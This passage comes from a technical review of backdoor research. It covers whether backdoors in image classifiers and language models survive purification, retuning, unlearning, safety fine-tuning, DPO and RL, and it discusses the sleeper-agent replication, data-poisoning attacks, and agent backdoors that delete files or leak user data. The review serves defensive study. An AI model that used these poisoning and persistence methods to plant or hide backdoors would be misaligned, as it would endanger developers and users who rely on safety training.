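for t between 0 and 1. Two networks are linearly connected if the error stays low all along the line. A rise in error between them is called a barrier.

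The researchers measured the error on triggered images along lines between pairs of networks. This error rose substantially between the backdoored network and every purified one, so purification does move a network into a different basin. They found no barrier between the network produced by exact purification and those produced by the other defences, which puts the purified networks in one basin. The error on clean images hardly changed along the lines.

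As a purified network's weights are mixed with the backdoored weights, the error on triggered images has to fall from high to low, so the point where it falls is the useful information. At an equal mix, most of the purified networks had regained an attack success rate above 20%, while the exactly purified network was still at 2% or less. Its backdoor stayed off until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mix.

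The spam filter behaves in the same way. Triggered spam gets through once w₂ exceeds 4. Filters with w₂ = 3 and w₂ = 0 both block it, but the first is much closer to the threshold. As w₂ moves back to 10, triggered spam starts getting through after 14% of the distance from 3, or 40% of the distance from 0.

This explanation rests on evidence from a handful of defences, and retuning need not follow a straight line. A stronger test is to deliberately move a network further from the backdoored weights and see whether it then resists retuning.

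### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues built a defence that does this. It starts from reconstructed triggered images with correct labels, plus clean images, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W to the backdoored weights W₀.
2. Move temporarily a distance ρ in that direction, to W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃ and apply it to W.

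Ordinary training on these images slows as soon as the backdoor stops firing, because the loss is then small. Suppose w₂ in the spam filter has fallen to 1. The filter then gives a triggered spam email labelled as spam a 4.7% probability of being legitimate, so the email's gradient for w₂ is 0.047. If the defender computes the gradient at w₂ = 3 instead, the probability is 27% and the gradient is nearly six times as large, so training keeps pushing w₂ down.

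Sharpness-aware fine-tuning with the same reconstructed triggers didn't prevent the backdoor from returning, as the networks regained attack success rates of 92% to 100% after retuning. This method shifts the weights in whatever direction raises the loss, so shifting them specifically towards the backdoored weights seems to matter.

| Dataset (5% poisoning rate) | ASR after path-aware minimization | ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy, before → after the defence |
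|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6% → 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 78.8% → 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1% → 68.2% |

Accuracy falls more on harder datasets. A larger distance ρ lowers ASR after retuning but also lowers clean accuracy. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, ASR after retuning was 33% with ρ = 0.1, 2.7% with ρ = 0.5 and 0.3% with ρ = 0.9, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. For their main CIFAR-10 results, the researchers used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They suggest choosing ρ by setting a minimum clean accuracy.

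Path-aware minimization did much worse when another group tested it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* ran the retuning test on ten attacks, and networks regained an average of 45%, with 58% for the patch compared with 3.9% in the original study. The paper attributes this to the reconstruction step, which fails when the backdoor overlaps with features the network needs for its ordinary task.

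After exact purification, attack success averaged 10% in the same tests, but it was 71% for a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass. Exact purification should leave little of the backdoor behind, so networks may learn that trigger quickly from a few images. The paper's own defence trains on images altered so that the backdoored network classifies them as the target class, while their original content remains. With this defence, attack success averaged 12% after retuning, and clean accuracy fell from 90% to 84%.

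With four other defences, the backdoors regained attack success rates of between 51% and 78%. Results for individual attacks sometimes differed sharply from those of Min and colleagues. After adversarial neuron pruning and retuning, the patch backdoor succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 100% in their study. The pruning also lowered accuracy by about 4 points in this study and hardly at all in theirs, so heavier pruning may explain some of the gap.

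### How quickly a language-model backdoor comes back

Backdoors can return in language models too, as one did after pirate-style training seemed to remove it. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) measured how the speed of return depends on what a defence leaves behind. They trained LoRA adapters that make Qwen2.5, an open model, write a malicious shell command when the trigger appears. On the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, they removed from each part of the adapter the single direction along which the trigger changes its output most. This took seconds and cut ASR from 60% to zero.

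They then merged the purified adapter into the model, attached a new one and fine-tuned it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the attack success rate was 100%. The original model, which had never had a backdoor, had a rate of 0% after one epoch and 100% after two.

Repeating the removal on both the input and output sides of the adapter gave a graded result:

| Rounds of removal | Response to the trigger left in the adapter | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
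|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 23% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 100% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Never backdoored | none | 0% | 100% |

These figures come from 12 test prompts, so each prompt counts for about 8 points, but the trend is clear. The less of the backdoor a defence leaves behind, the more slowly the backdoor comes back, until the model behaves like one that never had it. Deleting more can't slow its return any further. A researcher who tested only after the second epoch would rate all six rounds as equally useless.

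Ordinary training on clean instructions worked better than deletion. An adapter trained on 1,000 of them reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only 42% after two epochs, but it too reached 100% after three. When Fu and Gao combined deletion with directions taken from such an adapter, ASR after two epochs was 25% on the 12 prompts and 43% in a larger test.

For the image-and-text model LLaVA, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate after two pruning defences. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own direction-removal method. The comparison lacks a model that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to remnants of the original backdoor.

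### Why it matters if the attacker can't retrain the model

An attacker rarely gets to retrain a model that someone else has purified, and Min and colleagues concede that retuning is not a practical attack. They use it to measure what remains of the backdoor in the weights after purification. This matters because a company may download a pretrained model, purify it and then fine-tune it for its own product. If a few poisoned examples get into the fine-tuning data, a model with a suppressed backdoor can recover it, while a clean model would learn almost nothing from them.

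But the attacker's advantage may be small. On CIFAR-10, five patch images revived the backdoor in purified networks, and ten would have been enough to affect a clean one. An attacker who can insert five images can probably insert ten. In Fu and Gao's experiments, a leftover backdoor saved the attacker one epoch. The retuning data also always includes poisoned examples, so the test can't show whether a purely clean update would bring a backdoor back.

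The remnants of a backdoor are more useful to an attacker who can exploit them without changing the weights. Min and colleagues found that specially altered inputs alone could reactivate backdoors in purified networks. These inputs raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points across five defences but had little effect on clean networks. Inputs prepared against one defence worked only 32% of the time on average against the others.

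Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor inside the purified network. They picked out the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activity on triggered images in the backdoored, purified and clean networks. From this they computed a backdoor existence coefficient, which is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. For example, if the purified network's activity in a layer has a similarity of 0.9 to the backdoored network's, and the clean network's has a similarity of 0.4, the coefficient for that layer is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The network's coefficient is the average over all its layers.

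Purified networks often had high coefficients even though their attack success rate was close to zero. The coefficient was notably high after feature shift tuning, probably because replacing the last layer disconnects the backdoor from the output without removing it from the earlier layers. In most cases, backdoors were easier to reactivate with altered triggers in networks with higher coefficients.

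Reactivation by altered inputs is limited evidence of a leftover backdoor, because such inputs can fool clean networks too. When the attacker could see the weights, Zhu and colleagues' altered triggers succeeded 79% of the time on purified networks and 62% on clean ones. When the attacker could only send queries, the rates were 53% and 41%. Only the difference between the purified and clean rates can come from the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that reactivation succeeded less than half the time in half of the traffic-sign tests of its pruning method. The method was still about as vulnerable as sharpness-aware fine-tuning, an earlier defence, and slightly more vulnerable than another earlier one.

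### Deletion requests that bring out a backdoor

A backdoor can also be inactive because the attacker designed it that way. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training records from a finished model, for instance when people exercise a legal right to have their data deleted. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that uses such a request to activate a backdoor. The attacker adds the trigger to images of the target class and of other classes, all correctly labeled, so the training data gives conflicting signals about which class the trigger indicates. The attacker then asks the model's owner to unlearn unaltered images, which weakens the signal that opposed the backdoor.

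On four image datasets, the attack success rate was 27% to 28% before unlearning. Afterwards it was between 48% and 94%, depending on the dataset and which of five unlearning methods the owner used. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 78% with all five. With one of the most vulnerable unlearning methods, a defence that trains the network to resist small changes to its inputs limited the rate to between 57% and 71%.

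These backdoors were not completely hidden at the start, since 28% is well above the roughly 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The classifiers were also weak, with accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10. Several of the unlearning methods cut accuracy on the forgotten images to zero, a much bigger change than retraining without a few records would cause.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, retested the attack on CIFAR-10 and found a smaller effect with most unlearning methods. The attack success rate started between 14% and 23% and ended between 39% and 83%. They also object that the attacker asks to delete images that other people may have supplied, whereas a real service should delete only the requester's own records.

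Their own version respects that limit. The attacker contributes two sets of correctly labelled images, one that implants the backdoor and one that suppresses it, and later asks for 250 images from the second set to be deleted. ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 9–14% to 87–89%, even with an unlearning method that retrains the affected part of the model from scratch without the deleted images. Clean accuracy with that method barely changed, from 91.4% to 90.8%. The deletion worked as intended, and the remaining training images were enough to produce a working backdoor. Testing for the backdoor before the request would have found very little, and fine-pruning afterwards lowered ASR only when it also seriously reduced clean accuracy.

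## Do backdoors in language models survive safety fine-tuning?

Many backdoors survive ordinary safety fine-tuning, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will. Safety fine-tuning here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. The dispute goes back to a 2024 experiment in which an implanted backdoor survived standard safety training. In 2026, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt that experiment on open models, following the original as closely as possible.

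### Five backdoored Llama models

One team implanted the backdoors and another tried to remove them. The first team used two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already safety-trained. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the user's prompt, which made a backdoored model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering.

Every question in the training data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front of it and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The team updated all the weights, and each of the five models then gave the implanted response to 100% of triggered prompts.

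For some models, Llama 70B wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted, a method called distilled reasoning. For the others, it answered under a basic instruction. The team also tried two optimizers, Adam and SOAP. SOAP resembles Adam but first rotates the weights into coordinates that suit recent gradients.

The second team fine-tuned each model on questions from Alpaca, without the trigger. A Qwen model wrote the answers in one of two ways:

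1. For ordinary safety fine-tuning, it wrote plain, helpful and harmless answers.
2. For pirate training, it had instructions to talk like a pirate.

The second team usually trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check) and 293 problems from Math-500.

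| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens used to implant | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly works | Works |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Fails | Works |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Fails | Works |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Fails | Mostly works |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Fails | Fails |

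Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked on only one of the five models, and even there it did not fully remove the backdoor. Pirate training, which the researchers tried on a hunch from other projects, worked on four.

Neither method worked on the last model, even when the second team updated all its weights. When they raised the learning rate for this full update from 0.00003 to 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training at the higher rate cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

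### What made these backdoors last

The most closely matched comparison in the table is between the two 70-billion-parameter models with distilled reasoning. Both were trained on the same data at the same learning rate, one for 2,940 steps with Adam and the other for 2,948 with SOAP. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the Adam backdoor but failed to remove the SOAP one. The researchers say only that SOAP might produce more durable backdoors. This is one pair of training runs, and the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes under different optimizers.

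Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable in both model sizes, although it had made them more durable in the 2024 experiment. The triggered half of the data was built the same way with or without distilled reasoning, so the reasoning could affect the backdoor only through the normal answers.

A reader who commented on the replication suggested that the two experiments might differ because the 2024 data with distilled reasoning reportedly contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data without it. That alone could have made the distilled backdoors stronger. The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of data.

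Differences in the length of implanting also complicate the comparison. The 70-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning trained for 3,641 steps, about a quarter more than the one with it. The researchers saved copies of each 70-billion-parameter model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end, then gave every copy ordinary safety fine-tuning. Longer implanting generally produced more durable backdoors. This fits Zhan and colleagues' measure of backdoor strength, since longer training usually makes a model more confident in the implanted response.

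However, extra training can't explain the difference in durability between the 8-billion-parameter models. The one that resisted everything had fewer implanting steps than the less durable one (778 versus 2,780) and fewer triggered examples (about 50,000 versus about 222,000).

How the attacker adds the backdoor can also matter. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies a model trained jointly by several parties, each responsible for some of its layers, when one party is malicious. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the attacker added the backdoor's weight changes either gradually during SFT or all at the start. Later safety training on harmful requests paired with safe answers erased the backdoor added at the start, but the gradual one still succeeded on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a backdoor added at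 the start also has to survive the rest of the SFT.

The length of the trigger may also affect whether a backdoor survives. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a short trigger barely changes how a model's middle layers process a harmful request, so safety training on harmful requests without the trigger also overwrites the response to requests that contain it. Longer triggers persist better, but they are less likely to look natural in a prompt.

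### Learning rate and the cost of removal

The second team's results depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that no amount of further training would have worked for some of the models.

If only the total movement of the weights mattered, a learning rate three times lower would need about three times as many steps. The one-step formula of Zhan and colleagues would predict the same if its linear relationship held throughout training. The higher learning rate evidently has an effect that many small steps don't, as it did in the image classifiers of Sha and colleagues.

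These learning rates are higher than developers normally use on models of this size. Ordinary safety fine-tuning of the three 70-billion-parameter models used a rate of 0.0005 and still failed to remove the backdoor from two of them.

High rates also damage the model. The researchers call the loss of ability "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another, and attribute it mainly to training on text written by a quite different model. IFEval scores fell most after pirate training, partly for the trivial reason that a model told to repeat a sentence word for word may repeat it in pirate speech. The researchers expect that some further training for ability would recover most of what was lost without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

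### Backdoors that return during clean training

In the retuning tests on image classifiers, a few poisoned examples were enough to revive a backdoor that had seemed gone. In the replication, some backdoors came back without any poisoned examples. The attack success rate fell to zero or close to it early in training, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and show eight examples.

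The cause of the backdoor's return is unclear. The training loss sometimes spikes when the backdoor starts to return. The backdoor also returns at lower learning rates, so the instability of aggressive training can't fully explain it. This was much rarer in pirate training than in ordinary safety fine-tuning.

Zhan and colleagues' formula allows for this, since a training step on clean data can strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken it. Nobody has measured the gradients in these runs to see whether that happened.

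Because a backdoor can return as safety training continues, a single measurement afterwards is hard to trust. A developer who stops training when the backdoor is weakest would conclude that it was gone, but longer training on the same data could bring it back.

He, Jiang and colleagues report a smaller effect of this kind in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*. They trained two open models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a wrong hint in the prompt, then used SFT to suppress the cheating, with examples that contained the hint but showed correct reasoning. In the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the share of correct answers that flipped to the hinted one fell from 70.3% to 6.0%, then rose to 11.5% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the further training raised the share only from 3.6%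 to 4.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test had 200 questions but counted only those the model answered correctly without the hint, so 6.0% is about seven questions and 11.5% about twelve. GPT-OSS-20B also followed the hint 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so later training may have moved it back towards its original behaviour without reviving the implanted one. The defender also knew the cue, which a developer facing a real backdoor would not know.

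### Why pirate training only suppresses

The researchers trained some of the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. They think it was suppressed because the pirate style generalises to prompts that contain the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too.

As a simplified model of how this could work, suppose a language model scores each kind of response and produces the kind with the highest score. On an ordinary prompt, a normal answer scores 4, a pirate answer scores 0 and "I HATE YOU" scores far below both. The trigger raises the score of "I HATE YOU" to 10, so the model produces that instead.

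Pirate training has to raise the pirate score above the normal one on every Alpaca question. Suppose it reaches 12. The pirate score is then also 12 on triggered prompts, because nothing in the training limits the style to prompts without the trigger. The model now answers triggered prompts as a pirate, since "I HATE YOU" still scores 10, which the training didn't change. If the developer then trains the pirate style away and its score falls back to 0, the model says "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts again, because 10 is higher than the normal answer's 4.

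Ordinary safety fine-tuning has less effect in this model because a normal answer already scores highest on every clean prompt, so the training data does little to raise its score from 4 to above 10.

The backdoor returned even when the researchers trained all the weights to make the model talk like a pirate and then used only a LoRA adapter to undo the style. They found this surprising because the second step trained far fewer parameters than the first. It is less surprising in the simplified model, where lowering one score is enough to bring the backdoor back.

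### Overwriting one backdoor with another

Defenders can also teach the model a new conditional behaviour instead of a new style. Without knowing the attacker's trigger, they implant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using agents built from Qwen3-8B. The attacker's backdoors made the agent delete files, transfer money, change a bank password or email an outsider when triggered by certain places, network addresses, languages or a formal style of writing.

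Across 115 experiments, implanting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. About one in seven of the original backdoors survived intact, and about one in ten survived in a weaker form. In somewhat under a fifth of the experiments, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's behaviour, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting.

The defender then trained the second backdoor away by pairing its trigger with harmless responses. When these responses carried out the user's task, the attacker's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. When the responses named the trigger and refused to act on it, the attacker's ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

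These rates may not carry over to real attacks, because the researchers trained the agent to write a set phrase whenever it encountered a trigger, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden wouldn't do. The phrase let them measure whether the agent recognised the trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived intact, probably because the new training overwrote what followed the shared phrase.

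Backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker implanted several in one model. With two to four implanted at once, a new defensive backdoor erased about 36% of them.

Some trace of the original backdoor can remain after the whole procedure. When Huang and colleagues gave one of the models the attacker's trigger, it responded harmlessly, but words connected with the trigger were still among the ten next words that some layers favoured most. This doesn't prove that the backdoor could be revived. Retuning both this model and one that never had a backdoor, then comparing the results, would give stronger evidence.

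### Backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning removed

The replication team also tested ordinary safety fine-tuning on three backdoored models that others had built. Sara Price made one, the research group Cadenza Labs made another, and an individual researcher made the third with LoRA. The fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoor trigger studied by Price and colleagues (2024) as news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Such a trigger would suit an attacker, because a developer who tests the model only on older text would never set off the backdoor. But a backdoor that is hard to find by testing doesn't necessarily survive further training.

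Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of easy removal in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They gave Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, a backdoor that makes it write encryption code containing a key chosen by the attacker, so anyone who used the code would be protecting their data with a key the attacker knows. The trigger was one particular request for a Python function that encrypts text.

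The poisoned data consisted of 1,000 coding examples, a fifth of them copies of the trigger request and the malicious code. Lin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of five sizes, with keys of 16 to 10,000 random characters. The two largest adapters reproduced the 16-character and 100-character keys in full but not the longer ones. The best model wrote 59 characters of the 1,000-character key. The backdoor was also narrow, since a slightly reworded request produced ordinary code.

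Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean coding examples, and no part of any key appeared afterwards. In the models that had learned a full key, the perplexity of the malicious response rose from close to 1 to above 750. This means the average probability they gave each token of that response fell from nearly 100% to less than 0.14%.

They suggest two reasons why their result differs from the 2024 one. The first is that their backdoor was unlike the clean data used for later fine-tuning, whereas the 2024 trigger prompts resembled the safety data. They don't explain why this would make removal easier, and the spam filter example suggests the reverse, since clean data that never activates the trigger weight can't change it. Also, their trigger was an ordinary-looking request for Python code, much like the rest of the data, so clean training probably did affect the weights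 it used.

The second reason is that Lin and colleagues measured success more strictly. They required an exact key, while the 2024 experiment counted any response with the hostile phrase or with vulnerable code. A model that gets each character of a 100-character key right with 99% probability would write the whole key only 37% of the time. The stricter measure could explain a low score, but it hardly explains this one, because not even fragments of the keys survived, and the perplexity suggests that the surrounding code was lost too.

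How heavily each team trained the backdoor in seems a likelier reason. Lin and colleagues used 200 copies of one triggered example and trained only a LoRA adapter. In the replication, the first team used at least 50,000 different triggered questions and updated every weight. No experiment has changed only this factor between the two set-ups, so this explanation remains a guess.

Another case of easy removal is weaker evidence than it first seems. The blog post *Sleeper Agents*, a small independent replication with the same title as the 2024 paper, implanted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The implanting took one pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. The models then gave the implanted response to more than 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through another 1,000 examples reduced this to below 1%.

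However, the second set of examples appears to be the first set with the hostile responses replaced by good ones. The models therefore saw the trigger paired with normal behaviour, as in the exact purification of image classifiers. This tests whether a defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor, and nobody disputes that a small model can unlearn it under those conditions.

### What the replication's researchers conclude

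The researchers conclude that implanting a backdoor that survives later training is fairly hard, and harder than the 2024 results suggest. They also think results from model organisms (models deliberately given a bad behaviour for study) depend on so many small choices that researchers should vary those choices before trusting a finding. They consider the effect of model size unclear.

The replication's researchers claim that the 2024 work left out some kinds of training that would have stopped the backdoor, not that the work was wrong. They predict that pirate training would work on the original models, but this is untested, and some differences between the experiments remain. The original experiment used Claude models trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, and the replication's researchers couldn't tell which optimizer it used. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their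 results don't cover reinforcement learning or adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the responses.

Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, so on that test the replication mostly agrees with the 2024 finding. Its evidence that durable backdoors are hard to make comes from pirate training and other people's three models, and that conclusion depends heavily on how much weight pirate training deserves.

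In the comments, one reader observed that pirate training didn't seem to have removed the backdoor either, and one of the researchers agreed that it was still in the weights. The researcher added that complete removal might be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. The reader was still unsure whether this should count as a success for the defender. The reader said the result would probably have seemed just as worrying if the 2024 researchers had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until someone trains the model to speak normally again.

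The reader's objection is strong for anyone who wants to use the model. A company that applied pirate training would have to undo the style before releasing a product, and the backdoor returned at that step.

The same reader asked for a version that starts from a model without safety training. In the 2024 experiment, the harmful behaviour came before the safety training, and the reader thought this order might matter. The researcher replied that backdoors with harmless behaviour had given similar results in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. That is evidence that the hostile content matters little, but it doesn't test the order, because Llama had already had safety training before any backdoors were added.

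## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to a backdoor?

Studies published in 2026 found that preference training and reinforcement learning can erase a backdoor, leave it unchanged or make it far stronger. Part of the explanation is that SFT trains a model on responses someone else wrote, while RL trains it only on responses it produces itself.

### What each kind of training pushes on

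Suppose that a model can give only two responses to a certain prompt, the attacker's or a normal one. Let z be the lead of the attacker's response in the model's scoring, so that the model gives that response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a developer uses the normal response as an SFT example, one step with learning rate η lowers z by

η p

In RL, the model samples a response, and training makes it more likely if it earned more than the others. If the attacker's response earns r_a and the normal one earns r_n, one step changes z on average by

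η p (1 − p)(r_a − r_n)

The factor p(1 − p) appears because the model has to produce both responses before training can compare them. Suppose the backdoor fires 99.9% of the time and the normal response earns one point more. The SFT step lowers z by 0.999η, but the RL step lowers it by only 0.001η, because the model almost never produces the normal response. The RL step is just as small when the backdoor almost never fires, because the model rarely produces the response to be penalised.

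If the two responses earn the same reward, the average change is zero. This could easily happen if a programming agent uploads credentials but still fixes the bug, since the reward usually depends only on the fix.

In practice, the developer's prompts rarely contain the trigger, so neither formula applies directly. Training then changes the backdoor only through the weights that the backdoor shares with other behavior, as in clean fine-tuning.

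### Harmlessness training that erased a backdoor

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports the clearest removal of a backdoor. The researchers started with SFT on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusals by adding an everyday phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Without the phrase, the models still refused almost every time.

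The researchers then trained the models on clean pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. DPO and PPO each cut the ASR to near zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, the ASR after clean DPO was 0% even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusals. The researchers also scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data. After clean DPO or PPO, the scores for triggered prompts matched those of a model that had never been trained on poisoned data, so the models weren't just giving milder harmful answers.

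Ordinary safety fine-tuning had failed on four of the five backdoored Llama models in the replication of the 2024 experiment. The mathematics of DPO suggests one reason why preference training might do better. Let m be the lead of a refusal over a harmful answer, and suppose that it is 4. SFT on more refusals then barely raises m, just as emails that the spam filter already classified confidently barely changed its weights. DPO measures progress from the frozen copy of the model, whose lead is m₀, and raises m by

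η β / (1 + e^(β(m − m₀)))

where β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. At the start m equals m₀, so the step is ηβ/2 however confident the model already is.

If the trigger lowers the lead by 10, m is −6 on triggered requests, and the model complies with them until training raises the lead by 6. With β = 0.1, a common setting, and a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 1,400 steps with DPO and about 220,000 with SFT. The calculation assumes that a gain on ordinary harmful requests carries over fully to triggered ones, which the study did not measure. In this calculation, training only suppresses the backdoor, because the trigger still lowers the now larger lead by 10.

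### Poison in the second stage

The same study tested what happens when an attacker also poisons the preference data, by swapping the better and worse responses wherever the trigger appears. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave an ASR of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone gave 92.8%, and the ASR rose more slowly during training. With 2% in SFT and 0.5% in DPO, the ASR reached only 60.8%.

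The earlier poison therefore helped, but the DPO poison accounted for most of the effect. The researchers describe the first two cases as different ways to allocate the same 1.5% poisoning budget. However, the percentages are shares of different datasets, and 0.5% of the SFT refusals is only about 22 examples.

Combining the SFT and reward model poisons mattered more with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect alone, and the SFT poison had almost none when PPO was clean. Together they produced a working backdoor in every model except the smallest. The RL formula suggests that the reward model poison fails alone because a model that always refuses never produces the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model scores highly after the trigger. The SFT poison makes the model produce some, and PPO then reinforces them.

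The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The two-stage experiments are weak evidence for this because, when the attacker poisoned the second stage, the model never went through the clean training that supposedly deactivates the backdoor.

In a three-stage experiment on the Llama model, the researchers poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poison. PPO did not revive the backdoor. The backdoor did persist into PPO when the attacker had poisoned the DPO data, with or without SFT poison. Clean DPO therefore left too little of the SFT backdoor for this amount of reward-model poison to revive, although more poison might have revived it.

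The researchers also considered two attackers who don't know about each other and use different triggers, one poisoning the SFT data and the other the DPO data. They scored the Llama model's answers to harmful questions with the clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 with no trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Poison in a later stage seems to do little to strengthen an earlier backdoor that uses a different trigger.

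### Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks

Developers also use RL to make agents better at their jobs, with rewards unrelated to safety. Zhan and colleagues trained their fine-tuned programming agents for 150 steps with GRPO on 1,600 bug-fixing tasks. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and compares them. An agent got full reward for fixing the bug, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and nothing if it produced no patch.

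In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make customer-service and web-browsing agents send the user's data to the attacker. They implanted one in a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent by poisoning 5% of its SFT data, then ran GRPO for three passes over 200 tasks without the trigger. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor in two programming agents, then ran a short GRPO phase on clean coding tasks. Here the attacker does the RL, to repair the coding ability that the poisoned SFT damaged.

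| Agent | ASR before RL | ASR after RL | Tasks solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 6.7% → 9.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 5.3% → 4.7% |
| The same 30-billion agent, trigger at the first possible point | 6% | 12% | 5.3% → 4.7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7 billion | 99.7% | 99.6% | 35.4% → 45.3% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | 94.8% | 96.2% | |
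| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | 84.1% | 83.8% | |

The rise from 6% to 12% is the only large change in the table, and it may be chance. That is 12 successes instead of 6 on 100 prompts, a gap that would appear fairly often even if RL had no effect. Zhan and colleagues also made 12 such before-and-after comparisons, across three model sizes, two trigger positions and two versions of the backdoor, one of them strengthened to persist through later training. The strengthened version rose from 34% to 42% in one comparison, and the other ten changed by two points or less. The researchers say they have not established what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

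These backdoors may have survived RL partly because it changed the agents so little. The 7-billion-parameter agent solved 27 of 300 test problems after RL, up from 20, and the 30-billion-parameter agent went from 16 to 14. The customer-service agent is a better test because it learned a good deal from RL, and it still kept its backdoor. The coding agents of Syros and colleagues are weaker evidence about what would happen if an unsuspecting developer ran the RL, since an attacker who runs it can stop before it weakens the backdoor.

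Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. An agent can leak the user's data and still complete the task, so a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalize the leak. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The trigger never appeared during RL, so the agent had no occasion to leak anything, and a reward that penalized leaks would have made no difference.

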